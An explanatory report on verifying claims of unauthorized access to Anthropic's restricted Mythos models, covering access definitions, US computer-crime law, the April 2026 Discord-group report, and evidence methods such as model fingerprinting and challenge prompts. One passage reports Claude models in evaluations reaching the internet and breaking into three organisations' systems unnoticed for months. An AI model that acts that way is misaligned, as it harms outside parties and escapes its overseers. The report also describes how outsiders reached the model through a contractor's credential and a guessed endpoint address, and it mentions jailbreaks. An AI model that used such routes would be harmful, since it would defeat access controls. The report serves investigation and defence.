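# Establishing Whether Unauthorized Access to a Restricted AI Model Occurred

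## What counts as unauthorized access to a restricted AI model?

A restricted AI model is one that its developer offers only to approved people or organisations because it could do harm in other hands. The best-known examples are the Mythos models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic shared the first of them with a limited group of companies and institutions in April 2026, and warned that its ability to find security flaws in software made wider distribution too risky. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had access in June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. All of them got access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme.

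Mythos 5 has a public sibling, Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. Much of Fable 5's protection comes from limiting what it answers. For example, it passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. Mythos 5 relies more on restricting who can use it, so an outsider who gains access has defeated its main safeguard. When reports of such access appear, as they did about Claude Mythos Preview, the developer needs to know what counts as unauthorized access to determine whether they are true.

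### How a request reaches the model

The developer keeps the model's files on its own servers or a cloud company's, and users never hold a copy. Users have accounts instead, each of which records who the customer is and which models the customer may use. Each account has one or more credentials, such as a password or an API key (a long secret string that a program sends with every request). To use the model, a program sends the prompt and the key to an endpoint, the network address where the service receives requests. Software there checks the key, looks up the account's permissions and, if these include the model, passes the prompt to a server that runs the model and sends back the answer.

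A developer can authenticate every request through this chain without knowing who is at the keyboard, because a thief who has copied a key passes the check as easily as the engineer who owns it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident-response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists authenticating a user separately from verifying an identity and binding it to a credential.

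The same model can be available on several platforms. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's support page on the models it treats as riskier, lists the company's own apps, its developer platform, and three cloud services, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. For the Mythos models, up to version 5.2 of November 2026, the page gives the availability only as "approved partners". Anthropic's policies apply on every platform, but Anthropic does not always cut off access itself. When it had to withdraw two models in June 2026, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported.

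A partner may also build the model into an internal tool that employees log in to, which sends their requests to the developer under a single company key. The developer can then identify the company, but only the partner can tell which employee made a request. Outside evaluators also get access, often before any customers do. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined Anthropic's staff in testing Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

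### The definition and its neighbours

Unauthorized access is use of a restricted model by someone not approved to use it, or through a route not approved for that user. "Use" means that the model processed a request, so a failed login does not count, and neither does a stolen key that nobody has tried.

Misuse by an approved user is a different problem from unauthorized access. Suppose a security engineer at a Glasswing company uses Mythos from her own account to attack a competitor's network. She is an approved person using an approved route, so her account records will look ordinary, and the evidence against her is in what she asked the model to do.

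Getting past a model's refusals, or "jailbreaking" it, is also different from gaining unauthorized access. Anyone may use Fable 5, so a person who tricks it into answering a forbidden question has not used a model they were barred from. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaking. If an anonymous account posts impressive attack code and credits Mythos, one explanation an investigator has to rule out is that the code came from a jailbroken public model, which would not involve unauthorized access.

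Theft of the model's files is the worst of these cases for the developer and leaves the least to investigate. A thief can run the model on other hardware, where the developer has no logs and cannot revoke access. With unauthorized access, every request still passes through servers that the developer or a partner runs, so it can leave a trace there, and the developer can cut off the access.

### Four hard cases

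When an approved employee lends a login to a colleague, whether the colleague's use is unauthorized depends on what the developer approved. If the developer approved the company and let it choose which staff would have access, the loan may only break a password rule. If the developer approved named individuals, the colleague's use is unauthorized, even if both work on the same project. Use by a friend at another firm would be unauthorized in either case. The developer's logs could look much the same in all three situations, which is a reason to record in advance whom an approval covers.

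If a contractor uses a valid credential for testing one model to open a second model that the contract does not mention, the access is unauthorized. Approval covers only the model and purpose that somebody agreed to, even if the credential opens more. But the mistake is in the permission settings, and the contractor may not have known that the access was unauthorized. The definition does not require intent, so a finding of unauthorized access does not by itself establish that anyone was at fault.

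Resale is harder to judge from outside because it can be legitimate. Anthropic expects some companies to build products on Claude and serve their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Access through a reseller is authorized if the developer's agreement covers the end user. If an approved partner sells requests to customers the developer has never heard of and never agreed to, those customers' access is unauthorized.

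Finally, someone may win the developer's approval by applying with a false name, a borrowed company and a plausible story. The account is approved, the credential is genuine and the route is the right one, but the person using them is not the person the developer approved. The definition has to count this as unauthorized access, because otherwise a convincing enough lie would make the access authorized. This may also be the hardest case to detect, because the application could be the only false entry in the records.

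### When approval disappears overnight

Approval can also change, though these cases all assume it stays fixed while people try to get around it. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter came from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, with penalties for non-compliance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

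A reported jailbreak prompted the government's rule. An official told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, whereas Anthropic understood the complaint to concern Fable 5. The rule restricted who could use the model, although the concern in both accounts was about what it would say.

Commerce did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* judged its most likely basis to be the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence, and called the breadth of this use unprecedented. Anthropic could not comply selectively. It had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, five senators wrote in a letter of 3 August that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published, and so it shut both models off for everyone within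 hours. Commerce let a defined set of trusted partners back into Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, including those on "deemed exports", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. (A deemed export is a release of technology to a foreign national who is already in the country.)

The order restricted access by citizenship, so a French engineer at an approved American company would have been allowed to use Mythos 5 on the Friday afternoon but not that evening, even though she had done nothing and her login was the same. If an endpoint had stayed open by mistake, a request from her on the Saturday would have put Anthropic at risk of breaching the order, while the same request from an American colleague would have breached only Anthropic's own shutdown. A log of times and network addresses could not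 distinguish the two cases, because an address shows at best a user's location. Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

Approval also applies to a particular version of a model. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the industrial-security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco kept their access to the older Mythos Preview while other versions became unavailable, and that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. Use of Mythos in mid-June could therefore have been authorized or unauthorized, depending on the user and the version. An investigator has to compare each request with the approval in force for that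 user and version at that minute, which requires records of past approvals.

### What the law calls unauthorized

The main anti-hacking law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The Act defines only the second term, and so unclearly that federal appeals courts disagreed about its meaning for years. The digital-rights group EFF complains in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) that the Act never explains either term, which is not strictly true.

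The Supreme Court settled most of that dispute in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money, against department policy. The Court held 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains the reasoning with two folders. A user who is allowed to open Folder Y does not violate the CFAA by opening it for a bad reason, but a user who gets into Folder X without being allowed to open it may well violate it. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Justice Thomas, dissenting, preferred ordinary trespass law, under which permission to enter land for one purpose does not extend to entering it for another.

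On the majority's view, the Glasswing engineer who uses Mythos to attack a competitor has not violated the CFAA by using the model, because she was authorized to access it. She may have breached her contract and broken several other laws, and the attack itself is a separate legal question.

The following year, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same idea to terms of service in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ had collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court divided computers into those open to the public, those requiring permission that the user has, and those requiring permission that the user lacks. Public profiles require no permission, so ignoring LinkedIn's objection was probably not access "without authorization". The court also repeated an earlier holding that a breach of a website's terms, "without more",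 cannot establish liability under the Act. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and found only that hiQ had raised a serious question. According to Wikipedia's *HiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ later lost on the contract and the case settled. A court could thus find a breach of terms even where unlawful access seemed doubtful.

A restricted model has a gate, so hiQ's argument is little use to an outsider with a stolen key. The hard cases come out less evenly:

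- **The lent login.** In an earlier case, known as *Nosal II*, the Ninth Circuit held that a former employee who used current employees' credentials had acted without authorization. A borrower from outside the company is in much the same position.
- **The reseller.** Facebook users had given their passwords to a company called Power Ventures, which logged in as them. The court held the company liable for what it did after Facebook sent it an individual letter telling it to stop. The date of such a letter may decide a reseller's case too. A separate clause of the Act covers trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud.
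- **The contractor.** If the contractor broke through a block on the second model, this is Folder X. If the credential simply worked and only the contract said no, the answer is open. In a footnote to *Van Buren* the Court declined to decide whether limits in contracts or policies count as gates, and the Congressional Research Service sets out several ways to read it.
- **The false identity.** Neither *Van Buren* nor *hiQ* concerned permission that someone had obtained by lying. The wire fraud statute may be a better fit.

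Civil suits are also difficult because *Van Buren* read the Act's provision for them as requiring technological harm, such as corrupted files, and sending prompts and reading the answers does not cause such harm. For these reasons, a developer that announces "unauthorized access" may be describing a breach of its own rules that no court would call a crime.

### Three questions with separate answers

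Security practice covers more than criminal law does. Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login attempt, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. A lent login that breaks a partner's password policy is therefore an incident, regardless of how a court would rule. An API key that appears on a public forum is also an incident on most readings, even if nobody has used it yet. A developer can therefore truthfully declare an incident without establishing that unauthorized access occurred.

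Confirmation means establishing that access happened at all. The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues tells responders to make a preliminary review of each report to verify that an incident has occurred, take reports from outsiders seriously, and weigh known false positives before declaring an incident. Scope means how long the access lasted, which accounts and models it involved, and what the user did. The guide describes an incident's magnitude as often among the most challenging things to determine. It warns that responders who examine only the systems they already know about may underestimate the magnitude and leave the intruder active elsewhere. Attribution means linking the access to an account, a person, an organisation or a state. The guide sets a more modest goal here, telling responders to "attempt to determine" which threat actors were involved.

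Suppose someone uses a partner's key to send forty requests to a restricted model at three in the morning, from a network the partner does not recognise, and the partner can show that none of its staff or systems sent them. This is strong evidence of unauthorized access, but it does not identify who sent the requests. If the prompts have passed their retention period, it also does not show what the requests were for.

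A developer may learn who may have been involved, or how far the access could have extended, before it learns whether unauthorized access occurred. If a man boasts under his own name that he has used Mythos, the developer knows whom to ask but not whether he is telling the truth. If a developer finds that an exposed key could reach only one model and worked for only nine days, it knows the maximum scope of anything done with that key before it knows whether an outsider ever used it.

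Records may also tie every request to one account at one partner but not to a specific person, for example when forty people share the password.

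## What is known about the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* lists the first users as eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and around 40 other organisations. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of employees at these companies probably had access. Anthropic also uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, as AFP noted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The unauthorized access reportedly began with one of these vendors.

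Bloomberg broke the story on the evening of 21 April with *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The article reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since, which would make two weeks of use. Bloomberg cited one person familiar with the matter and documentation that its reporters had viewed.

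### One anonymous source

Nearly all the detail comes from that one person, who asked Bloomberg for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Long extracts from the article in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* show that the person took part in the access. The person had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor for a company that Bloomberg chose not to name, and had permission to use Anthropic models for that work. The forum was a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. By the source's account, the group combined the worker's existing access with an educated guess about Mythos Preview's online location. The guess relied on how Anthropic had named earlier models, which was exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup that works with several developers.

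Guessing the address correctly should not have been enough, because the service also checks which models an account may use. If the story is true, either the worker's permissions included Mythos Preview or the service did not check permissions at that address. In either case, the other members of the Discord forum would have lacked authorization, because a contractor's permission to evaluate models does not extend to them.

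The source also said that the group had sent Mythos no cybersecurity prompts, asking instead for things like simple websites, and that the group had access to "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models".

Some parts of this account are more credible than others. The source risked losing work, and perhaps legal trouble, by admitting the access, which supports the basic claim. But people who track down unreleased models as a hobby have a reason to boast about reaching this one. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck made a similar point in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), comparing Anthropic's marketing to a hacking contest in which "success includes claims of unauthorized access to Mythos".

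The claim of harmless purpose is weaker because it protects the person making it. The source also said the group chose simple tasks to avoid detection by Anthropic, so the choice of prompts is at least as much evidence of caution as of good intentions. One member of the group also may not know what the others typed.

### What Bloomberg saw

Bloomberg had more than the person's word. Its opening paragraph mentions only "documentation", but SiliconANGLE and The Next Web both specify screenshots and a live demonstration, which a member of the group provided, according to Gizmodo. Reporters with no stake in the claim therefore saw the evidence, but the group chose what to show them.

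The demonstration could support only some of the claims. It is evidence that the group could reach the model around the time the reporters watched. To support the claimed start date, Bloomberg would have needed older evidence, such as a reliably dated screenshot from 7 April. The demonstration also provides no evidence about what the group had asked Mythos over the previous two weeks, or about other models unless the group showed those too.

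### What Anthropic said

Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic gave the same sentence to Bloomberg, AFP and several other outlets over two days, so the articles quoting it are not separate confirmations.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access, but neither confirmed nor denied that the access occurred. The mention of a vendor environment could reflect either a finding by Anthropic's investigators or a claim in the report.

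Anthropic also told the payments-news site PYMNTS on 22 April that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its third-party vendors or of any impact on its own systems, according to the site's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. This leaves open what happened inside the vendor's environment, where the source said the access took place. If the group did use Mythos Preview, servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company would ordinarily have processed the requests, so Anthropic presumably meant that the users had not got into anything else, such as its internal network. The statement was also early, made a day after Bloomberg published its report.

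Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* adds that unnamed people familiar with the matter linked the activity to an external development platform, separate from the production service through which customers' programs reach Anthropic's models. Their account supports the vendor part of the story if they did not get their information from Bloomberg's source. Because Techopedia did not identify them, outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

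### From "investigating" to "breached"

Bloomberg's headline presented the access as a fact, although the article's first sentence attributed the claim. Other outlets went further. AFP's opening line had Anthropic investigating "unauthorized access", and the words "a report claiming" appeared only in the quotation lower down. Tom's Hardware wrote in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* that "Anthropic was breached because of a breach at Mercor". It also wrote that the worker had opened the model to "colleagues", whereas the Bloomberg extracts describe members of a Discord channel. The difference would matter to an investigator because a vendor can check its staff list for colleagues but not for strangers from a chat forum.

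Anthropic's reassurance also changed as outlets repeated it. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, relaying another outlet, said a spokesperson had described the breach as "contained" and as having affected no Anthropic systems. Anthropic had said only that it had found no evidence that its systems were affected. Futurism wrongly reported that the company had found no evidence of any unauthorized access to Mythos. Lindner told Fortune that if a random Discord forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China". He was inferring this from how easy the access seemed, and the article contains no evidence of Chinese access.

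The claim then entered the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI-generated summaries. The summary in *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) describes the model as facing "unauthorized access by hackers". A second entry, *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* (2026), misnames the model and also treats the access as established. Anyone counting incidents from the monitor could count one unconfirmed report as two confirmed cases.

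Some coverage stayed close to the evidence. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* attributed each claim about the group to Bloomberg. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, noted the full scope was unclear and repeated another paper's remark that nobody had identified the vendor. The Reserve Bank of Australia was by then discussing the implications for the financial system with other agencies. Techopedia's unnamed people may be a separate source, but otherwise all these accounts of the access come from Bloomberg's source, the material the group showed Bloomberg, and Anthropic's short statement.

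### No published outcome

As of early December 2026, no published outcome of Anthropic's investigation has turned up in its later posts, letters from Congress or later Bloomberg reporting. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered Mythos to about 150 more organisations on 2 June. The expansion does not show what the company had concluded about the reported access in April.

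Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a long post of 31 August, does not mention the April report, though it would have been the most natural place for an update. It describes a company-wide security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. Anthropic dated the start of the drive to early April, so it probably did not begin as a response to Bloomberg's story of 21 April.

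Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes separate incidents that could be mistaken for the outcome of the case Bloomberg reported. During tests involving a third-party evaluation environment, Claude models reached the internet and gained "unauthorized access" to three organisations' systems. One of the models was Mythos 5, and the earliest incident dated from April. Bloomberg's story, by contrast, was about people using a model without approval.

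In response to the July disclosure, Casar (2026) and 21 other members of the House of Representatives sent Anthropic 17 questions on 10 August about models breaking into outside systems. None of the questions concerned the Discord group. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called Anthropic's reply insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs.

According to the second letter, in which Casar relayed Anthropic's own account, the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for roughly three months, until the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July. Looking for misbehaving models differs from checking who is using a credential. Still, the delay is a reason not to read much into the absence of evidence in Anthropic's April statement, made one day after the allegation about a vendor.

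A finding could still be in one of Anthropic's longer documents. The most likely are its August Risk Report, the system cards (technical reports that accompany new models) for later versions of Mythos, and the risk factors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale.

### The claims and the records that would settle them

| Claim | Who made it | Independent corroboration | Records that would settle it |
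|---|---|---|---|
| The group used Mythos Preview | Bloomberg's anonymous source | Partial: Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which the group supplied | Requests to the model under the worker's credential, including one at the time of the demonstration |
| The route ran through a vendor | The same source | Possible: Techopedia's unnamed people | The vendor's login records, matched to Anthropic's request records |
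| Access began on 7 April | The same source | None published | The time of the first such request |
| Regular use continued until the report | The same source | None for regular use; the demonstration supports access on one occasion | The dates and number of requests |
| The purpose was harmless | The same source | None published | The stored text of prompts and outputs |
| The group reached other unreleased models | The same source | None published | The credential's permissions in April, and its requests to every other model |
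| No sign of spread beyond vendors or of effects on Anthropic's systems | Anthropic | None published | Access records for Anthropic's internal systems and other vendors, preferably with an outside reviewer |

Anthropic should hold many of these records itself. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik said the company can "log and track model use", in an article reproduced as techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. Few users were approved, so regular requests to Mythos Preview from a contractor's evaluation account in the model's first two weeks should stand out, unless that contractor was also approved to test it.

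Billing data may also help. Glasswing members' credits paid for use at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. To charge these rates, Anthropic has to count each account's tokens. If it also counted them for vendors' evaluation accounts, the counts could show when and how heavily the group used the model, even after the prompts were deleted.

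Investigators would need the text of the prompts and answers to determine whether the use was harmless, because a simple website and a piece of attack code can be the same length and usage counts would not distinguish them. If neither Anthropic nor the vendor kept that text, the source's account may be the only evidence left. The claim about other unreleased models is easier to test. The permissions attached to the worker's credential in April would list the models it was supposed to open, and the request records would show whether the group had used any of them. Investigators would also have to search the records for models outside that list, since a missing permission check is one possible explanation for how the group reached Mythos.

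## How much can a screenshot or live demonstration prove?

A claim of unauthorized access to a restricted model has four main explanations: the claimant forged the evidence, used a different model, is an approved user showing off, or is telling the truth. Bloomberg's reporters faced these possibilities when a member of the Discord group gave them a live demonstration of what looked like Mythos Preview.

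A claimant may have used a different model without knowing it. Someone who pays a reseller for "Mythos" but gets a cheaper model could demonstrate it to a journalist in good faith.

| Evidence | Rules out forgery? | Rules out another model? | Rules out an approved user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | No | No | No |
| Live demonstration with the claimant's own prompts | Partly, since the claimant could prepare the answers | No | No |
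| Live demonstration with prompts chosen by a witness | Mostly | No | No |
| Answers that match the genuine model's answers to the same questions | Yes, if a witness asks the questions | Mostly, except for close relatives of the model | No |
| A fresh random string from the claimant, found in the developer's logs | Yes | Yes | No |

A screenshot or live demonstration cannot prove that access was unauthorized, because the user may have been approved. To rule that out, the developer has to find out whose account sent the requests and whether the person using it had approval.

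### What a screenshot leaves out

Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot of the result, so a screenshot mainly shows that the claimant knows what the real page should look like. A screenshot of an unreleased model can still be useful evidence if it contains a detail that was not public at the time, though that detail may have leaked in some other way. The Mercor breach reportedly exposed how Anthropic names its models, so a correct name for Mythos Preview would not have shown that anyone had used it.

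The raw response that a program receives is better evidence than a screenshot of it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, every response carries a unique request ID, which customers can quote when they ask for support. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that some responses also contain an encrypted signature, which the service uses to check that Claude produced the reasoning. The developer can look up a request ID, and an invented one won't match any record. A real ID shows that the claimant has seen the response, but an approved user may have sent the request and shared the response with them.

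A live demonstration is harder to fake than a screenshot, especially if the witness chooses the prompts. It is weaker evidence when the prompts are easy. The Discord group reportedly asked for things like simple websites, which many public models can also build.

### Substituted models

A chat window can display one model's name while sending prompts to a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models using their own credentials and do not document where the requests go. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on each of three services. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the services, the answers from "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On medical exam questions,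 "Gemini 2.5 Flash" scored about 37% at all three services, compared with 84% on Google's own service.

The GateScope study (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*) found similar problems at commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through a single account. Using the developers' own services, the researchers asked 24 models 55 questions, 12 times each, about mathematics, science, geography and recent events. They then trained a classifier for each model on features such as the answer's correctness, formatting and number of reasoning steps. On test answers from known models, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.968 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1).

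Lin and colleagues then tested ten gateways. At the worst one, the classifier recognised only 13% of "GPT-5" answers as GPT-5, compared with 97% on OpenAI's own service. Three other gateways came within three percentage points of OpenAI's figure.

Resellers have a financial motive to substitute cheaper models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced version failed the paper's test at five of the platforms, and the higher-priced version failed at one.

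Substitution seems much rarer on OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses which provider handles each request. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tested 96 endpoints there that advertised open models, and 92 matched the advertised model. An investigator should therefore ask where the claimant got the access. None of these studies tested a restricted model, but a seller of fake "Mythos" access would be less likely to be caught, because few buyers could compare the fake with the original.

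### How model fingerprinting works

Asking a model its name does not establish which model is answering. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A hidden instruction made every substitute model in the study claim to be the advertised one.

Model fingerprinting identifies a model from the way it responds to chosen questions. A fingerprint comes from the model's own characteristics, whereas a developer adds a watermark deliberately, as *AdaptPrint* (2026) explains. The KBF method, short for "knowledge-boundary fingerprinting", has three steps:

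1. **Choose the questions.** The auditor looks for facts with numerical answers at the edge of what the genuine model knows. Most models know the famous facts, and on very obscure ones a model's answer changes from one attempt to the next. In between are questions to which the genuine model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models tend not to give.
2. **Collect reference answers.** The auditor asks the genuine model each question several times under different settings and keeps the questions with consistent answers. Another round of questions shows how often the genuine model still disagrees with its own earlier answers. The auditor takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate.
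3. **Test the difference.** The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint, counts the mismatches, and calculates how probable it is that the genuine model would produce at least that many. If the probability is below 5%, the endpoint fails.

Suppose there are 200 questions and the upper estimate is a 5% chance of a mismatch on each. The genuine model would give about 10 mismatches. The chance of 16 or more is below 5%, so 16 is enough to fail an endpoint. The chance of 30 or more is below one in a million.

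Fang and colleagues tested this method on 16 models. It caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models, or in 28 more on a larger set in September 2026. Zero false alarms in 44 tests is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 7%.

Error rates for the same tool can vary widely between studies. LLMmap, an older fingerprinting tool, wrongly rejected 5 of the 16 genuine models (31%) in Fang and colleagues' comparison. Zhang and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 3% in a controlled test. Fang and colleagues were comparing LLMmap with their own method, which may explain part of the gap, but the two teams also used different models and settings. An investigator who relies on a fingerprint should first measure its error rates on the models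 and settings in the case.

Parikh's method needs only one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Many models answer "lavender", but a model that gives "petrichor" once will tend to give it again. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then calculated which model was most likely to have produced a new set of answers. With 40 answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions that a service puts before the user's message) lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

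Fingerprints are less reliable in long conversations because models pick up the style of what came before. Tian had a DeepSeek model take over conversations from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet after four turns. A classifier that detected the DeepSeek model 97% of the time in its own conversations detected it only 72% of the time after the switch. Tian also compared the genuine Sonnet's answers in long conversations with reference answers from fresh ones, and this test wrongly flagged 28% of the sessions.

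Tian sends the same conversation to the genuine model and compares the replies. This caught 81% of substitutions after four replies, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. A journalist without access to the genuine model cannot do this, but can at least insist on starting a new conversation.

Even a good fingerprint match may have more than one explanation. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found a flagship model, sold under a proprietary brand, whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model. The seller may have built its product on Qwen or may be serving Qwen under another name. Zhang and colleagues say a match supports a conclusion about which model is behind an endpoint but does not prove it.

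### Why an unreleased model is harder to identify

Each of these tests needs reference answers from the genuine model, which only the developer or an approved partner can collect.

Without reference answers, an outsider's test may give a misleading result. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that a simple identifier assigns every answer to some model on its list, even when the real one is missing. Parikh's method assigns an unknown model to its nearest relative. If an outsider had tested the real Mythos Preview in April, the test might well have identified it as an older Claude model, the same result as if the group had put a false label on a public one.

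Some methods can detect that a model is not on the list. GateScope's classifiers misclassified none of five unfamiliar models as a known one. In a test with 20 known and 5 unknown models, *CAPTA* (2026) detected 89.9% of the unknown ones and correctly identified 94.7% of the known ones. But an "unknown" result would fit any unlisted model, so it would not show that the model was Mythos.

*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn about an unnamed model's identity. A model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 without its developer's name. Users tried about 300 times to get it to identify itself but got no credible answer. Xi used its published specifications to narrow 422 candidates to six, then compared token counts for the same text. Ox Alpha's count was always exactly 75 higher than that of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company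 Zhipu, whether the text was short or long, English or Chinese. A constant difference would be expected if both models split text into tokens the same way and Ox Alpha's service added a fixed hidden instruction.

On 23 August Xi's evidence pointed to the GLM-5.3 line but did not identify the variant. Three days later Zhipu revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi's method allows "cannot attribute" as a result when the evidence is too weak.

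Identifying the model's family would not settle a claim of access to Mythos, because a relabelled public Claude model belongs to the same family. Mythos 5 is even harder to identify than Mythos Preview, because its answers to ordinary questions may be too similar to those of its public counterpart, Fable 5, to tell the two apart. Questions about cybersecurity might distinguish them, since Fable 5 does not answer those itself.

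### Challenge prompts

If the developer can find the claimant's request in its logs, it does not have to judge the model's answers. It can give the claimant a long random string, ask them to include it in a prompt to the restricted model within the next few minutes, and then search its logs for the string. A matching log entry should show which model processed the prompt, when, and under which credential. A string of 32 random hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so anyone is extremely unlikely to send the right one by chance.

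Security researchers already label their requests in a similar way. HackerOne connects companies with outside researchers who look for security flaws. Its *traffic identification* describes a header, a labelled line sent with a web request, where researchers can put their username so that a company can recognise their tests. Ullrich (2025), in *X-Request-Purpose*, noticed such headers in traffic to decoy servers and warned that anyone can send one. The string in a challenge prompt has to be fresh because anyone who has seen a fixed label can copy it.

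OpenRouter recently used its own records to check an outsider's evidence about a model. One of the four mismatches that Parikh found on OpenRouter was an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers and billed token counts matched Google's Gemma 4. Parikh reported this on 14 October 2026, and the provider replied that it was serving the official Llama model. The next day OpenRouter matched Parikh's requests to the endpoint in its records and reproduced the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint was no longer listed.

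A matched challenge string shows that the claimant could get a prompt to the restricted model that day. It does not show that they could do so two weeks earlier or that they lacked approval. An approved engineer would pass the test, and so would an outsider with an approved friend willing to paste in the string. Asking the claimant to send back the model's answer would not help, because the friend could forward that too.

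The developer also has to avoid creating a match itself. If an employee pastes the claimant's email into the restricted model to get a summary, the string will appear in the logs under the employee's account.

A failed challenge is harder to interpret. The claimant may have lost access since the original use, or the request may have gone through a cloud platform whose logs the developer did not search. A truthful claimant may also refuse the challenge, because a match would reveal the credential and perhaps the person behind it. Bloomberg's source feared reprisal and would have had good reason to refuse.

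A drawback of the test is that the developer has to leave the access open until it ends. The developer has also invited the test request, so calling that request unauthorized would be awkward. The test is mainly useful for identifying a credential whose earlier requests the developer can then examine.

### Putting the evidence together

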